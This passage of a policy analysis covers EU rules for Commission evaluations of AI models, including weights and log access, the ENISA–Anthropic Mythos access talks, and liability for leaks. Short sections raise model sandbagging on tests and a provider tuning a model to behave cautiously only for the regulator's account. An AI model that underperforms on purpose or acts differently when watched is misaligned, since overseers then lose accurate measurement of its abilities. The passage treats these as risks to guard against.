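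It wanted a strong cybersecurity rule for both the Commission and the experts, based on Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That article requires protection suited to the risk, including encryption where appropriate, and regular tests of whether the protection works. Regular testing would have been a real improvement, but Article 32 doesn't name a technical standard, so providers still wouldn't have had a fixed benchmark for judging the office's security.

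The final regulation partly meets the companies' requests. The Commission must now "take into account and assess" an expert's security procedures, which could mean an inspection or just a careful reading of the policy. The AI Act's general duties to protect data and delete it when no longer needed also apply to experts. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft ignored these duties. The Commission may have added them late, since a cross-reference in the same article points to the wrong paragraph, which could happen if someone inserted a paragraph without updating the reference. The regulation contains no new cybersecurity rule for the Commission itself.

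The industry had raised similar concerns about the Code of Practice. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to documentation so detailed that it could reveal trade secrets or create "information hazards" (facts that help someone do harm). The possible trade secrets it listed included each stage of a model's training and the ways the model's architecture departs from standard practice. It also opposed giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, because companies normally admitted only selected testers, under security and confidentiality restrictions.

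The same paper called for more flexible rules on how companies protect their own model weights. It is a little awkward for an industry to ask for flexible rules for itself and firm ones for its regulator, although the two requests come from different documents and perhaps different companies. The paper also recommends relying on recognised technical standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which suggests a way to reconcile the two requests. If the EU AI Office publicly committed to such a standard, providers could compare its security with their own.

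### Indemnity

Neither association asked the Commission for an indemnity, a promise to cover a provider's losses after a leak. The unsigned paper on the Code doesn't include that request either. A company could have asked for one privately, but no such request appears to be publicly known.

The nearest recorded demand concerns responsibility rather than money. CCIA Europe pointed out that the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and argued that switching off logs would conflict with that duty. BSA similarly argued that regulators expect developers to keep strict custody of their weights, so a regulator shouldn't also force them to give others access. A provider could fairly ask who would be to blame if a copy held by someone else leaked, but BSA used the conflict to argue against handing over the weights at all. That makes sense for safety,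 because compensation wouldn't get stolen weights back.

### What the Commission changed

The Commission made several concessions on procedure but kept its main powers. The draft's wording in the table comes from PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* and the associations' comments.

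| Subject | What the industry asked for | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' security | Mandatory and verified (CCIA Europe) | Commission takes it into account | Commission takes it into account and assesses it |
| Objections to experts | Formal right to object (CCIA Europe) | No such right | Reasoned observations, no veto |
| Experts' copies of data | Strict deletion when the contract ends (CCIA Europe) | No specific rule | AI Act's general duty to delete data no longer needed |
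| The Commission's own security | Strong cybersecurity rule (CCIA Europe) | None | None beyond existing law |
| Model weights | No third-party access (BSA) | Access possible | Access possible |
| Access at the level of the provider's employees | Delete it (BSA) | Included | Included, and not the upper limit |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Delete the power to stop them (both) | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to "disable" them |
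| Live data from a model | Consult the provider on the method (CCIA Europe) | Commission decides | Commission decides, but may invite proposals |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks (CCIA Europe) | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Time to object before the Commission discloses claimed secrets | Extensions for large or complex cases (CCIA Europe) | One week | One week |

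The rule on employee-level access became wider in one respect. The draft included "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and in the final text the Commission's access "may include but is not limited to" those levels. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had objected on the day the draft appeared that a standard based on employee access would vary from company to company. A company that lets hundreds of engineers see its source code would face a broader demand than one that lets in ten. PPC Land reports that the association wanted to replace the phrase with access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

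In return, the final regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This is looser than AI & Partners' wording, but it gives a provider grounds to contest a request. If the Commission wants to know whether a model can write malicious software, for example, it would struggle to justify requesting the plans for the next model.

AI & Partners also objected that a provider couldn't contest the terms of access before complying. The final regulation adds no special procedure for contesting them. A provider must give access without undue delay and within the Commission's deadline, and must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

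### Should the Commission be able to see the weights?

Uuk supports access to weights because testers can miss some risks if they can only send questions and read answers. For example, a model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. He cites the independent evaluator METR, which wrote that its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model". With the weights, testers can examine the calculations inside the model as it answers, or train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

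The METR example supports deeper access, but not necessarily access to the weights. Uuk explains that METR couldn't have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. A provider could show testers the reasoning a model writes before it answers and still withhold the weights. Uuk also wants the Commission to test each model with and without its safeguards, which a provider could arrange on its own computers.

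BSA replied that outsiders with the weights could retrain a model and put it to new uses, far beyond what a regulator needs. It cited a 2024 RAND report that listed 38 ways to attack the security of weights and named governments and organised criminals as likely thieves. BSA preferred access through a programming interface with an audit trail, joint testing, or a secure environment in which the provider keeps custody. It added that the final Code of Practice allows this kind of access and doesn't require signatories to give evaluators the weights.

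BSA also feared the precedent. If the EU can demand weights, other governments can too, including some with worse security or hostile aims. Even if each government's risk of a leak is small, the combined risk can be serious. To use invented numbers, if five governments each had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10 percent.

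Some of the industry's legal arguments are weaker. CCIA Europe contrasted the draft's long list with the AI Act, under which the Commission may request access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools". Its quotation left out the Act's next words, "including source code". BSA quoted the whole phrase but still asked the Commission to remove source code from the draft. Removing it would have changed little, because the Commission's power to request source code comes from the Act.

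BSA had a stronger point about computers a provider doesn't own. The draft allowed access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but many providers run their models on other companies' clouds and may have no legal right to give officials access. BSA wanted the rule to cover only infrastructure the provider owns or controls. The Commission kept the broad wording. If anyone can download a model, access to its weights isn't in dispute, since the Commission can download them too.

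The final regulation permits "access to model weights" without specifying where the weights must be. The Commission could study them on the provider's premises without taking a copy, which would address much of BSA's security concern. But the regulation doesn't clearly rule out asking for a copy, and the security of the office's own computers would matter far more if the Commission took one.

The Commission also kept the power to "modify" a model's state, although BSA wanted evaluators only to inspect it. BSA worried that officials or experts could change the behaviour of a model that customers were using. The final wording refers to modifying the state "during interaction with the model", which suggests that testers may change only their own session, but it does not clearly rule out changes to the public product.

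### Should the provider be able to watch the test?

A log is an automatic record of who used a system, when, and what they did. The draft let the Commission require a provider to switch off and remove any log that could record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

BSA objected that without logs a provider couldn't check whether officials and experts were using their access only for the stated evaluation. CCIA Europe added that companies need logs to monitor security, and that switching them off might break rules enforced by data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators.

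The security argument for logs is good. Suppose a thief steals an expert's login and begins copying source code at three in the morning. With logs, the provider's security team could notice and block the account. Otherwise, only the expert and the Commission could raise the alarm, and neither may have noticed the theft. When intruders got into email at the OCC, the American bank regulator, the company hosting the email noticed them.

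Uuk called the power to disable logs "welcome and proportionate", because a provider that can watch the Commission's tests can adapt the model to them. If the first day's questions are all about one family of viruses, the provider could make the model more cautious about those viruses before the second day. It could also limit the change to the Commission's account, so that the model passes while ordinary users still get the dangerous answers. Volkswagen did something similar when it gave its diesel cars software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

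Adapting a model can be legitimate. If the provider fixes the weakness for every user, the public is safer, although the Commission may underestimate how weak the safeguards were when the test began. OpenAI and UK AISI worked in roughly this way, but UK AISI was helping the company improve its safeguards. An evaluation that could lead to a fine needs to measure the model before the provider adapts it.

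Logs can also expose the office's secrets. A full log contains every test question and every successful jailbreak, so the provider's computers hold a copy of the Commission's work, which could leak from there too.

Even with logs switched off, a provider could still cheat. It has to set up the access, so it knows a test is coming and could give the testers an unusually cautious version of the model from the start. The Commission could guard against this by asking some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers.

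The two sides may be arguing about different parts of the log. A provider could record logins, which files are opened and how much data leaves the system, but not the questions or answers. That would catch many thieves and tell the provider little about the test. BSA suggested a "jointly agreed logging protocol", and CCIA Europe proposed controlled testing environments that keep logging on. The final regulation would allow such an arrangement but doesn't require it, since the Commission may disable logs only "to the extent necessary".

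The Commission made a small concession to the industry by dropping "and remove". A provider can leave its logging software in place and turn it back on after the evaluation, but it still can't see what is happening to its model while the logs are off.

The dispute over logs also depends on the dispute over weights. If the Commission had its own copy of a model, it could test the copy on its own computers, where the provider couldn't log the test or change the model halfway through. The Commission would then have no reason to disable any logs, but it would hold the most dangerous file an office could lose. If the weights stay with the provider, they are safer from the office's mistakes, but the provider can watch the test unless someone limits its logs. In April, the industry's position was that there should be no third-party access to weights and no power to stop logging, which would have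 left the Commission relying on the provider to agree to a fair way of keeping records.

### Anthropic's offer to ENISA

In April 2026, Anthropic first showed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It gave access only to vetted organisations, under Project Glasswing. EU officials wanted ENISA to have the model too, but ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act and couldn't order Anthropic to hand it over.

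Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported on 11 May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to the model and that Anthropic had not yet agreed to do the same. Around that time, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". A Commission spokesperson warned that the EU would get access, if needed, once the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that European regulators still depended on companies volunteering access.

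Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. In Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source said the priority was to agree on terms and build a framework "guaranteeing secure access to the model".

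Anthropic had good reason to care about this, since outsiders had reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April through a contractor's access. Giving ENISA access would have created another set of logins that could be stolen and, if ENISA used Mythos to look for flaws in European systems, a list of those flaws that could be stolen too.

The US export controls of 12 June complicated the talks by barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the talks turned to whether Anthropic could keep its promise to ENISA without breaking the controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations for a time.

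On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. Techzine reports that ENISA may use it only for defence and didn't get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The security terms that concluded the talks are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic won strict protections or the two sides spent the summer on other matters.

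About 102 days passed between the weekend of Anthropic's offer and the Commission's announcement. The export controls were in force for 18 of them. The controls may have caused more than 18 days of the delay, because Anthropic may have needed American approval even after they ended. Some of the rest came from what Techzine calls months of wrangling over the nature and scope of access.

The EU also lacked a secure place to test such models, which was one of the things the two sides had to settle in May. The Commission and ENISA are planning a standard arrangement for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026.

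OpenAI's experience suggests that a long delay wasn't inevitable. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it got Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI may have accepted more risk, asked for less or avoided the worst of the American restrictions.

The US government has also asked companies to hold models back over security. Later in September, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared their models with partners. If the companies agreed, they would lose some of the best outside scrutiny available, even if the testers protected their files well.

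### Protection or delay?

Some of the industry's demands would protect the public while barely hindering oversight. The Commission may keep a standing list of independent experts, so it could inspect their security when they join, without delaying an evaluation. It could check that experts have deleted their files after the work is finished. The Commission could adopt both practices without changing the regulation.

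One test of the other demands is whether better security at the office would satisfy them. Anthropic's insistence on secure access passes, because ENISA eventually got the model, but BSA wanted no third-party access to weights however good the Commission's security became. Refusing all such access may still be the right policy for copies of the weights, which nobody can recall after a theft. But it limits what a regulator can find out, which benefits the companies under supervision.

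A right to object to experts would help a provider keep out someone with close ties to a rival, but a provider could also use it against the most demanding evaluator on the list. The final regulation avoids most of the danger of misuse by letting the evaluation continue while the Commission considers the complaint. The regulation would protect providers better if it let them comment before the expert saw anything confidential, with a deadline of a few days so that an objection couldn't delay the test for long.

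CCIA Europe asked for two longer deadlines on grounds of fairness and complexity, and both requests need similar care. The first would give providers two more weeks to answer preliminary findings, which would delay a fine. The wait could matter if a model seems dangerous, because the regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures only before it opens proceedings, a limit that Uuk had called arbitrary. The second would give providers more time before the Commission discloses a disputed passage. That might prevent harm if the passage describes a weakness that the provider is still fixing, and CCIA Europe would have had a stronger case for this extension if it had also mentioned the danger to the public.

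Delay can harm the public too. While ENISA waited for Mythos 5, other organisations were already using it to find flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic had moved on to version 5.1 by the time ENISA could start. The harm from waiting for perfect security depends on how the office would use the model. A few weeks' delay may matter little for a routine check of a provider's paperwork, but a lot for an agency trying to find flaws before attackers do.

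Companies also have more bargaining power in some places than in others. ENISA and the British testers can get a model only on terms its developer accepts, so a demand for better security can keep them from starting work. The Commission can compel access, so the industry's demands in Brussels were mostly requests to change the rules, and the Commission could reject the ones it disliked. Because the Commission has less need to win companies' cooperation by taking security seriously, it is more important that someone other than the companies checks how well it protects their files.

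## Who pays if the office leaks?

Whoever suffers a loss from a leak would usually have to bear it. In both the EU and the United States, a company can sometimes claim compensation from the government, but such claims are hard to prove. An indemnity could make payment faster and more certain, but no AI company is publicly known to have demanded one.

A leak can cost the provider money because the provider's trade secrets lose value once a rival has them, and because the provider must repair any safeguard whose weakness has become known, perhaps while the model is offline. The provider can add up the cost of repairs from staff time, computing bills and refunds, but it can only estimate what a lost secret was worth. A leak can also harm third parties. For example, criminals might lock a hospital's computers with help from a jailbroken model. The hospital has no contract with the office and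 probably never knew that the leaked file existed.

### Suing the EU

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the EU pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. A provider would sue in the General Court, normally within five years, and either side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The test comes from the European Court of Justice's *Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Bergaderm and Goupil v Commission* (2000). Bergaderm made a sun oil containing an ingredient that the Commission restricted because it might cause cancer. The company went into liquidation, and it and its chief executive claimed about 314 million French francs. They lost, but the judgment set the conditions claimants must still meet. The EU must have broken a rule meant to give rights to individuals or companies, the breach must be sufficiently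 serious, and it must have directly caused the damage. Other judgments, including one quoted in the case-law collection Nordic Procurement Enforcement, list a separate condition that the damage must be real.

The more choice the officials had, the more serious the breach must be. If they had little or none, simply breaking the rule may be enough. If they had a wide choice, the claimant must show that they "manifestly and gravely" disregarded its limits.

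A provider would probably find it easier to claim compensation if an official leaked its file than if hackers stole it. An official who emails a Model Report to a journalist has broken the treaty's duty of secrecy, which allows no discretion. If hackers steal the same report, the provider has to challenge the Commission's security decisions, and the EU's cybersecurity regulation requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The Commission could also argue that the regulation exists to protect EU systems and gives companies no rights. The provider would probably need evidence of a glaring failure, such as months of ignored warnings.

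If an official sells a file to a rival, the Commission could say that the official wasn't performing any duty. The Court of Justice has interpreted official duties narrowly. In *Sayag v Leduc* (1969), it held that an official driving visitors to a nuclear site in his own car was performing his duties only if the circumstances were exceptional. The provider could still argue that the Commission should have supervised the official better.

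### Two leaks that the EU paid for

The closest precedent is the European Court of Justice's *Adams v Commission* (1985). Stanley Adams worked for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In February 1973 he wrote to the European Commission about Roche's anti-competitive practices, asked it to keep his name out of the matter, and later sent it internal documents. In October 1974, after Adams had moved to Italy, Commission officials gave copies of some documents to staff at Roche subsidiaries. The officials had removed the marks they thought could identify the source, but Roche still worked out that it was probably Adams.

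On 8 November Roche's lawyer told the Commission that the company might file a criminal complaint against the informant for economic espionage. Officials thought the lawyer was bluffing and made no attempt to find the informant, Adams. Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December as he crossed the border with his family. His wife killed herself ten days later, while he was in custody. A Swiss court later gave him a one-year suspended sentence.

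The judges called the Commission imprudent for handing over the copies without asking Adams, but did not decide whether that alone made it liable. They held it liable because, after the lawyer's visit, it had a duty to do everything it could to warn Adams and did nothing. A provider could use this reasoning after a theft from the EU AI Office. The cybersecurity rules don't clearly require the Commission to tell a provider about a breach, but *Adams* suggests it may have to pay for harm that a warning would have prevented.

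The court then halved the damages because Adams had been negligent too. He hadn't told the Commission that the documents themselves could identify him, hadn't asked how it was using them, and had returned to Switzerland without checking the risk. Fabri (2012), in *The Price of Whistle blowing*, calls this outrageous, because Adams had no right to follow the investigation and was wise to limit his contact with the Commission. The criticism is persuasive for a lone informant, but less so for an AI company, which has lawyers and engineers and knows better than officials which parts of its documents would help an attacker. If the company didn't point those parts out to the office, a court might well reduce its damages.

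The Commission made Adams a voluntary payment of £25,000 in 1980, according to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament. The judgment gave the two sides nine months to agree on a sum, but eight months later he had received nothing under it. A British minister explained in Hansard's *Mr Stanley Adams* (1986) that the Commission wanted full documentation of his losses because it feared a reprimand from the EU's auditors. Adams accepted £200,000 that year, according to Bennett's *Whistleblower faces murder plot charge* (1993). This was twelve years after the officials handed over the documents.

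The press leaks in *Yves Franchet and Daniel Byk v Commission* (Court of First Instance, 2008) came from OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Franchet had been director-general of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and Byk a director there. OLAF investigated irregularities in Eurostat's contracts and sent files on the two men to prosecutors in Luxembourg and France without telling either man. It also publicly described them as guilty of crimes, partly through leaks to the press.

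The court held that OLAF had breached the presumption of innocence, the confidentiality of investigations and the principle of sound administration. It held that the Commission had also breached the presumption of innocence in its public statements. According to eucrim's *The Judgment of the Court of First Instance*, the two men received €56,000 for the damage to their reputations and their feelings of injustice, plus costs, and the Commission did not appeal.

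Awards for damage to reputation seem to have stayed at around this level. In 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay a Greek researcher €50,000, according to FRA's *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025). Wahl (2025), in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*, explains that an official press release had contained false information about her. None of these claimants had lost a trade secret, so the sums are a poor guide to what an AI company might win. It would claim lost profits, which could be much larger but would need much more evidence.

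### Proving the source and the loss

If a provider's report appears online, the provider first has to show where the leak came from. The provider has its own copy, and the Commission may have shared others with national authorities, outside experts or a rival's advisers. If all the copies are identical, the text alone won't show which one leaked.

Marian Kočner, a Slovak businessman, claimed €100,000 from Europol, the EU's police agency, after the Slovak press published intimate conversations from his phones. Europol had held the data, and part of the claim concerned a separate complaint. The General Court rejected the claim in 2021. According to Agence Europe's *Murder of journalist Jan Kuciak*, Europol proved that it wasn't the only body with access to the data, because it had already sent transcripts to the Slovak authorities.

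In 2024 the European Court of Justice reversed this part of the judgment. eucrim's *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability* explains that a victim only has to show that data was handled unlawfully while Europol and a member state were cooperating, and does not have to prove which of them was responsible. Kočner received €2,000. The ruling depends on Europol's legislation, and the AI Act has no similar rule for files that the Commission shares with national authorities.

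The full judgment in *Franchet and Byk* gives providers some help. When a leak could have several causes, and the institution is best placed to explain it but offers no evidence, the court can hold the remaining uncertainty against the institution. But the Commission could respond as Europol did, by showing that others also had the file.

A provider that can prove where the leak came from must also prove how much it lost. For a trade secret, it must estimate what it would have earned if the secret had not leaked. A rival that used a stolen training method is unlikely to admit it, and might have found the method independently within a few months. To calculate the loss, the provider might also have to give the court, and the Commission as defendant, more confidential documents about its business.

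Repair costs are easier to document, but the leak didn't create the flaw. If the provider would have had to fix it anyway, a court might award only the extra cost of fixing it in a hurry. Third parties would find causation even harder to prove. The hospital would have to show that the criminals used the leaked jailbreak rather than another, and the best evidence would probably be in the provider's logs. Even then, the Commission could argue that the criminals' decision to attack broke the direct link between the leak and the damage.

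### The United States

American law protects companies better against an official decision to disclose their secrets than against a theft. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, gives companies no right to sue, but the Administrative Procedure Act lets them ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. Under that law, the court can block an unlawful release but can't award damages, so a review is of little use once the secret is out.

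Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the government may have to compensate a company for disclosing or using its trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides, which the agency could disclose to the public and use when it considered competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Whether the government had to pay depended on what it had promised when it received the data. From 1972 to 1978, a statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could claim compensation for marked data it submitted in those years. It couldn't do so for data it submitted later, because it knew by then that the law offered less protection.

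An AI company that gave CAISI files under a firm promise of secrecy could make a similar claim if the government later decided to publish them. But the Fifth Amendment mainly covers what the government does with its authority, so a theft by hackers or an employee's unauthorised leak usually wouldn't count as a taking. The company might also sue for breach of contract if its agreement with CAISI is binding and allows for damages.

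That leaves the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees where a private person would be liable under state law. The act doesn't cover the negligence of independent contractors, such as the one that managed the bank regulator's email system, and it doesn't allow claims without fault. It also excludes decisions that involve policy discretion, and the government would probably argue that an agency's choice of how much to spend on security is such a decision. A company would have a better chance if the agency had ignored a specific, mandatory security rule.

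Careless publication is easier to challenge in court than a poor choice about security. Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals sued the Food and Drug Administration for posting the company's trade secrets about a thyroid drug on the agency's website. In 2005 a federal appeals court let the negligence claim proceed because officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets that the law protects. The EU courts make much the same distinction between forbidden disclosures and debatable choices about security.

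The US government and a contractor agreed in 2022 to pay $63 million after hackers stole the background-check files of more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The claims against the government relied on the Privacy Act, which protects individuals, so an AI company couldn't use that law to recover the value of a stolen training method.

CAISI couldn't promise on its own to cover whatever a company might lose. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided, and an open-ended indemnity could cost any amount. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two makers of the herbicide Agent Orange wanted the government to reimburse them for what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court refused to read an unwritten indemnity into their contracts, partly because of this act. An agency can usually promise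 a capped sum if it has the power to make the agreement and sets the money aside. Congress can authorise more, as it has for some dangerous defence work.

### What would an indemnity add?

In an indemnity, the parties agree in advance on most of what a court would otherwise have to decide. It needs to specify what triggers payment, such as proof that a confidential file left the office without permission. A cap limits the total. The office would then pay without anyone having to prove that its officials were at fault.

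The waiver of fault would change EU law. Holcim (Romania) sued the Commission after thieves allegedly stole its greenhouse gas allowances, and argued among other things that the Commission should pay even if it was not at fault, which is known as strict liability. The Court of Justice dismissed Holcim's appeal in 2016, according to New Law Journal's *Holcim (Romania) SA v European Commission*.

American nuclear law shows how such a scheme can work. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large nuclear plants bought $60 million of private insurance, and the government covered up to $500 million of damage above that. A 1966 amendment let victims of a sufficiently serious accident claim compensation without proving negligence. The money was mainly for the public, who would otherwise have had to sue a company that the accident might have bankrupted.

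Even with an indemnity for AI files, the parties could still dispute the source of a leak. A provider whose own copy had leaked would have an incentive to blame the office. The office could reduce these disputes by giving each recipient a slightly different version of each document, so that the wording of a leaked copy identified its source. The parties could also name an independent investigator in advance and agree to accept that person's finding.

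### One leak, with and without an indemnity

Suppose an official emails a Model Report to the wrong person, who posts it online. The report describes a training method and a jailbreak that still works. The provider values the lost trade secrets at €20 million and spends €3 million on repairs. Criminals use the jailbreak against a hospital, which loses €5 million. These figures are invented.

The official broke the duty of secrecy and had no discretion to send the report, so the provider has a good chance of proving a sufficiently serious breach. The email also shows the source of the leak. If the provider can prove only €4 million of its trade-secret loss, and €2 million of the repairs would have been necessary anyway, the court would award €4 million plus the remaining €1 million for repairs, a total of €5 million, probably years later. If the provider had ignored a warning for two weeks,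 the court might halve that to €2.5 million, as it did for Adams. The hospital would probably get nothing from the EU, because it would struggle to prove a direct link between the breach and its loss.

Now suppose hackers stole the report through a software flaw that the Commission was two days late in fixing. A court would be unlikely to call that a grave failure, so the provider would probably receive no compensation.

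An indemnity could pay the same amount in both cases. Suppose it covers all documented repairs, a fixed €3 million for trade secrets and any damages the provider owes third parties, up to €10 million in total. The provider would receive €6 million soon after the investigator confirmed the source. If the hospital then won €5 million from the provider, the office would pay the €4 million remaining under the cap and the provider would pay the other €1 million.

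| Loss | Amount | Likely court award after the wrong email | Likely court award after the hack | Payment under the indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | €20 million | €4 million | Nothing | €3 million |
| Repairs | €3 million | €1 million | Nothing | €3 million |
| Harm to the hospital | €5 million | Nothing | Nothing | €4 million, if the hospital wins against the provider |
| Total | €28 million | €5 million | Nothing | Up to €10 million |

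The indemnity helps the provider most after a hack, when the provider would struggle to prove fault. After a misdirected email, the indemnity would pay less for the provider's trade secrets than a court would award, so the agreement should state whether the provider could still sue for the difference.

### Should the public pay?

The best argument for an indemnity is that it would give the office a financial reason to protect its files. Suppose the office faces a 5 percent chance each year of a leak that costs it the full €10 million. Its expected cost is €500,000 a year, so a security improvement that halves the risk saves €250,000 a year on average. An official could cite that figure when asking for money to replace an old email system.

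The office's financial incentive to prevent leaks disappears if someone else pays for them. In the United States, most court awards against the government come from a central fund rather than the budget of the agency at fault. An EU indemnity paid from the general budget would have the same weakness. But if the EU AI Office had to pay €10 million itself, it might have to cut the staff who supervise models. Insurance could spread the cost, and an insurer would want to inspect the office's security before setting a premium. The Commission's current rules don't guarantee an outside inspection like this.

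An indemnity could also make officials more candid about their mistakes. Under Article 340, an admission of carelessness helps the provider win its case. If payment doesn't depend on fault, the office can describe what went wrong without owing more. It would still have some reason to avoid discovering a leak, so the indemnity could require a larger payment if the office warns the provider late.

The main objection is that taxpayers would be insuring some of the world's richest companies. These companies profit from selling models that need supervision, and they can buy insurance or absorb a loss of a few million euros. If someone else paid for the consequences, they would also have less reason to tell the office which passages are dangerous or to fix a known flaw quickly. A deductible (the first part of each loss, which the provider pays itself) would help. The industry could also fund the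 scheme. Congress moved toward this for nuclear power in 1975, when it began replacing the government's indemnity for commercial plants with a pool that operators pay into after an accident.

Money also can't undo misuse. If a leaked transcript helps someone make a biological weapon, paying the provider does nothing for the weapon's victims. In the example, the hospital gets money only if it first wins a case against the provider. A public fund could pay victims directly, but they would still have to link their injuries to the leak.

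The case for using public money is strongest for repair costs, which are fairly small and easy to document. A quick repair also protects everyone who might suffer from the jailbreak, while compensation for trade secrets benefits only the provider and its shareholders. The office could limit the indemnity to repairs that the provider starts within two days of a warning, which would encourage both sides to act quickly.

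## Can an office check a model without holding the most dangerous material?

Compensation comes only after a leak, but an office can limit beforehand what a thief could find there. It can examine the most sensitive material where the provider keeps it and take away only its own conclusions. How well this works depends on how deep the examination has to go and how easily the provider could mislead the examiners.

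### How much access does a check need?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, and lets testers retrain the model on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the calculations inside the model.

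The paper combines these with the amount of information testers receive and proposes three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | What testers learn about its safeguards | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | A list of safeguards and known vulnerabilities | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Grey-box | How the filters are built, their thresholds and their error rates | A significant jump in abilities |
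| 3 | White-box | The filters themselves, and attack prompts from the safety training data | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Deeper access makes an evaluation more reliable. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may miss a dangerous ability that none of those inputs reveals. But deeper access also gives testers more to leak. A skilled tester can work out details of the model's architecture from its word probabilities alone, and might be able to reconstruct some of the weights with white-box access.

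Deep access doesn't always require a copy of the weights, however. Charnock and colleagues point out that a provider can offer some white-box tools through an interface while keeping the model on its own servers. That weakens the case for giving the Commission a copy. They conclude that companies can probably manage the remaining risks, but they base this on practices in other industries and don't count how often evaluators leak.

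The Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Long documents about a model's safeguards are of little use to testers who have only a week, but they could still be useful to a thief. An office with little time would do better to ask for fewer documents and deeper access to the model.

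### Testing through a logged interface

The simplest arrangement is an account on the provider's servers. The office sends questions to the model, and the provider logs the traffic. Only the model's answers leave the provider, and the office can see how the model behaves with and without its safeguards. This mainly requires computing power and the testers' time.

A thief could still steal the login, or copy dangerous answers and working jailbreaks from the office's computers. Automatically expiring accounts reduce the risk from stolen logins. To reduce the risk of copying, testers can leave full transcripts on the provider's servers and take away only scores and short descriptions.

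Testers may not learn much through an interface in a short time. The independent evaluator METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before the model's release and could see its reasoning, but ran only a few of its own tests. METR's assessment relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

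### Working on the provider's premises

If testers work in the provider's offices on its computers, they can examine the inside of a model without taking a copy, and only their notes and conclusions leave the building. They can also ask engineers about a strange result and look up the original records.

A reading room lets officials see sensitive documents without their office keeping copies. The provider would send the office a Model Report without its sample answers about pathogens, and officials would read those answers in the room. Charnock and colleagues list precautions common in other industries, including escorts, visitor screening and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. American bank regulators have moved toward this approach since the theft of the OCC's email.

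Officials can still photograph a page or remember a short jailbreak. Someone could check their notes for dangerous details before they leave, but that person should work for the office, because a provider could also remove criticism.

Distance is a practical problem for the EU AI Office because most leading AI companies are in California. A provider could set up a reading room in its European office or at a law firm in Brussels. Each visit would still take longer than opening a file the AI Office already held, which matters in an emergency.

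### A secure environment under joint control

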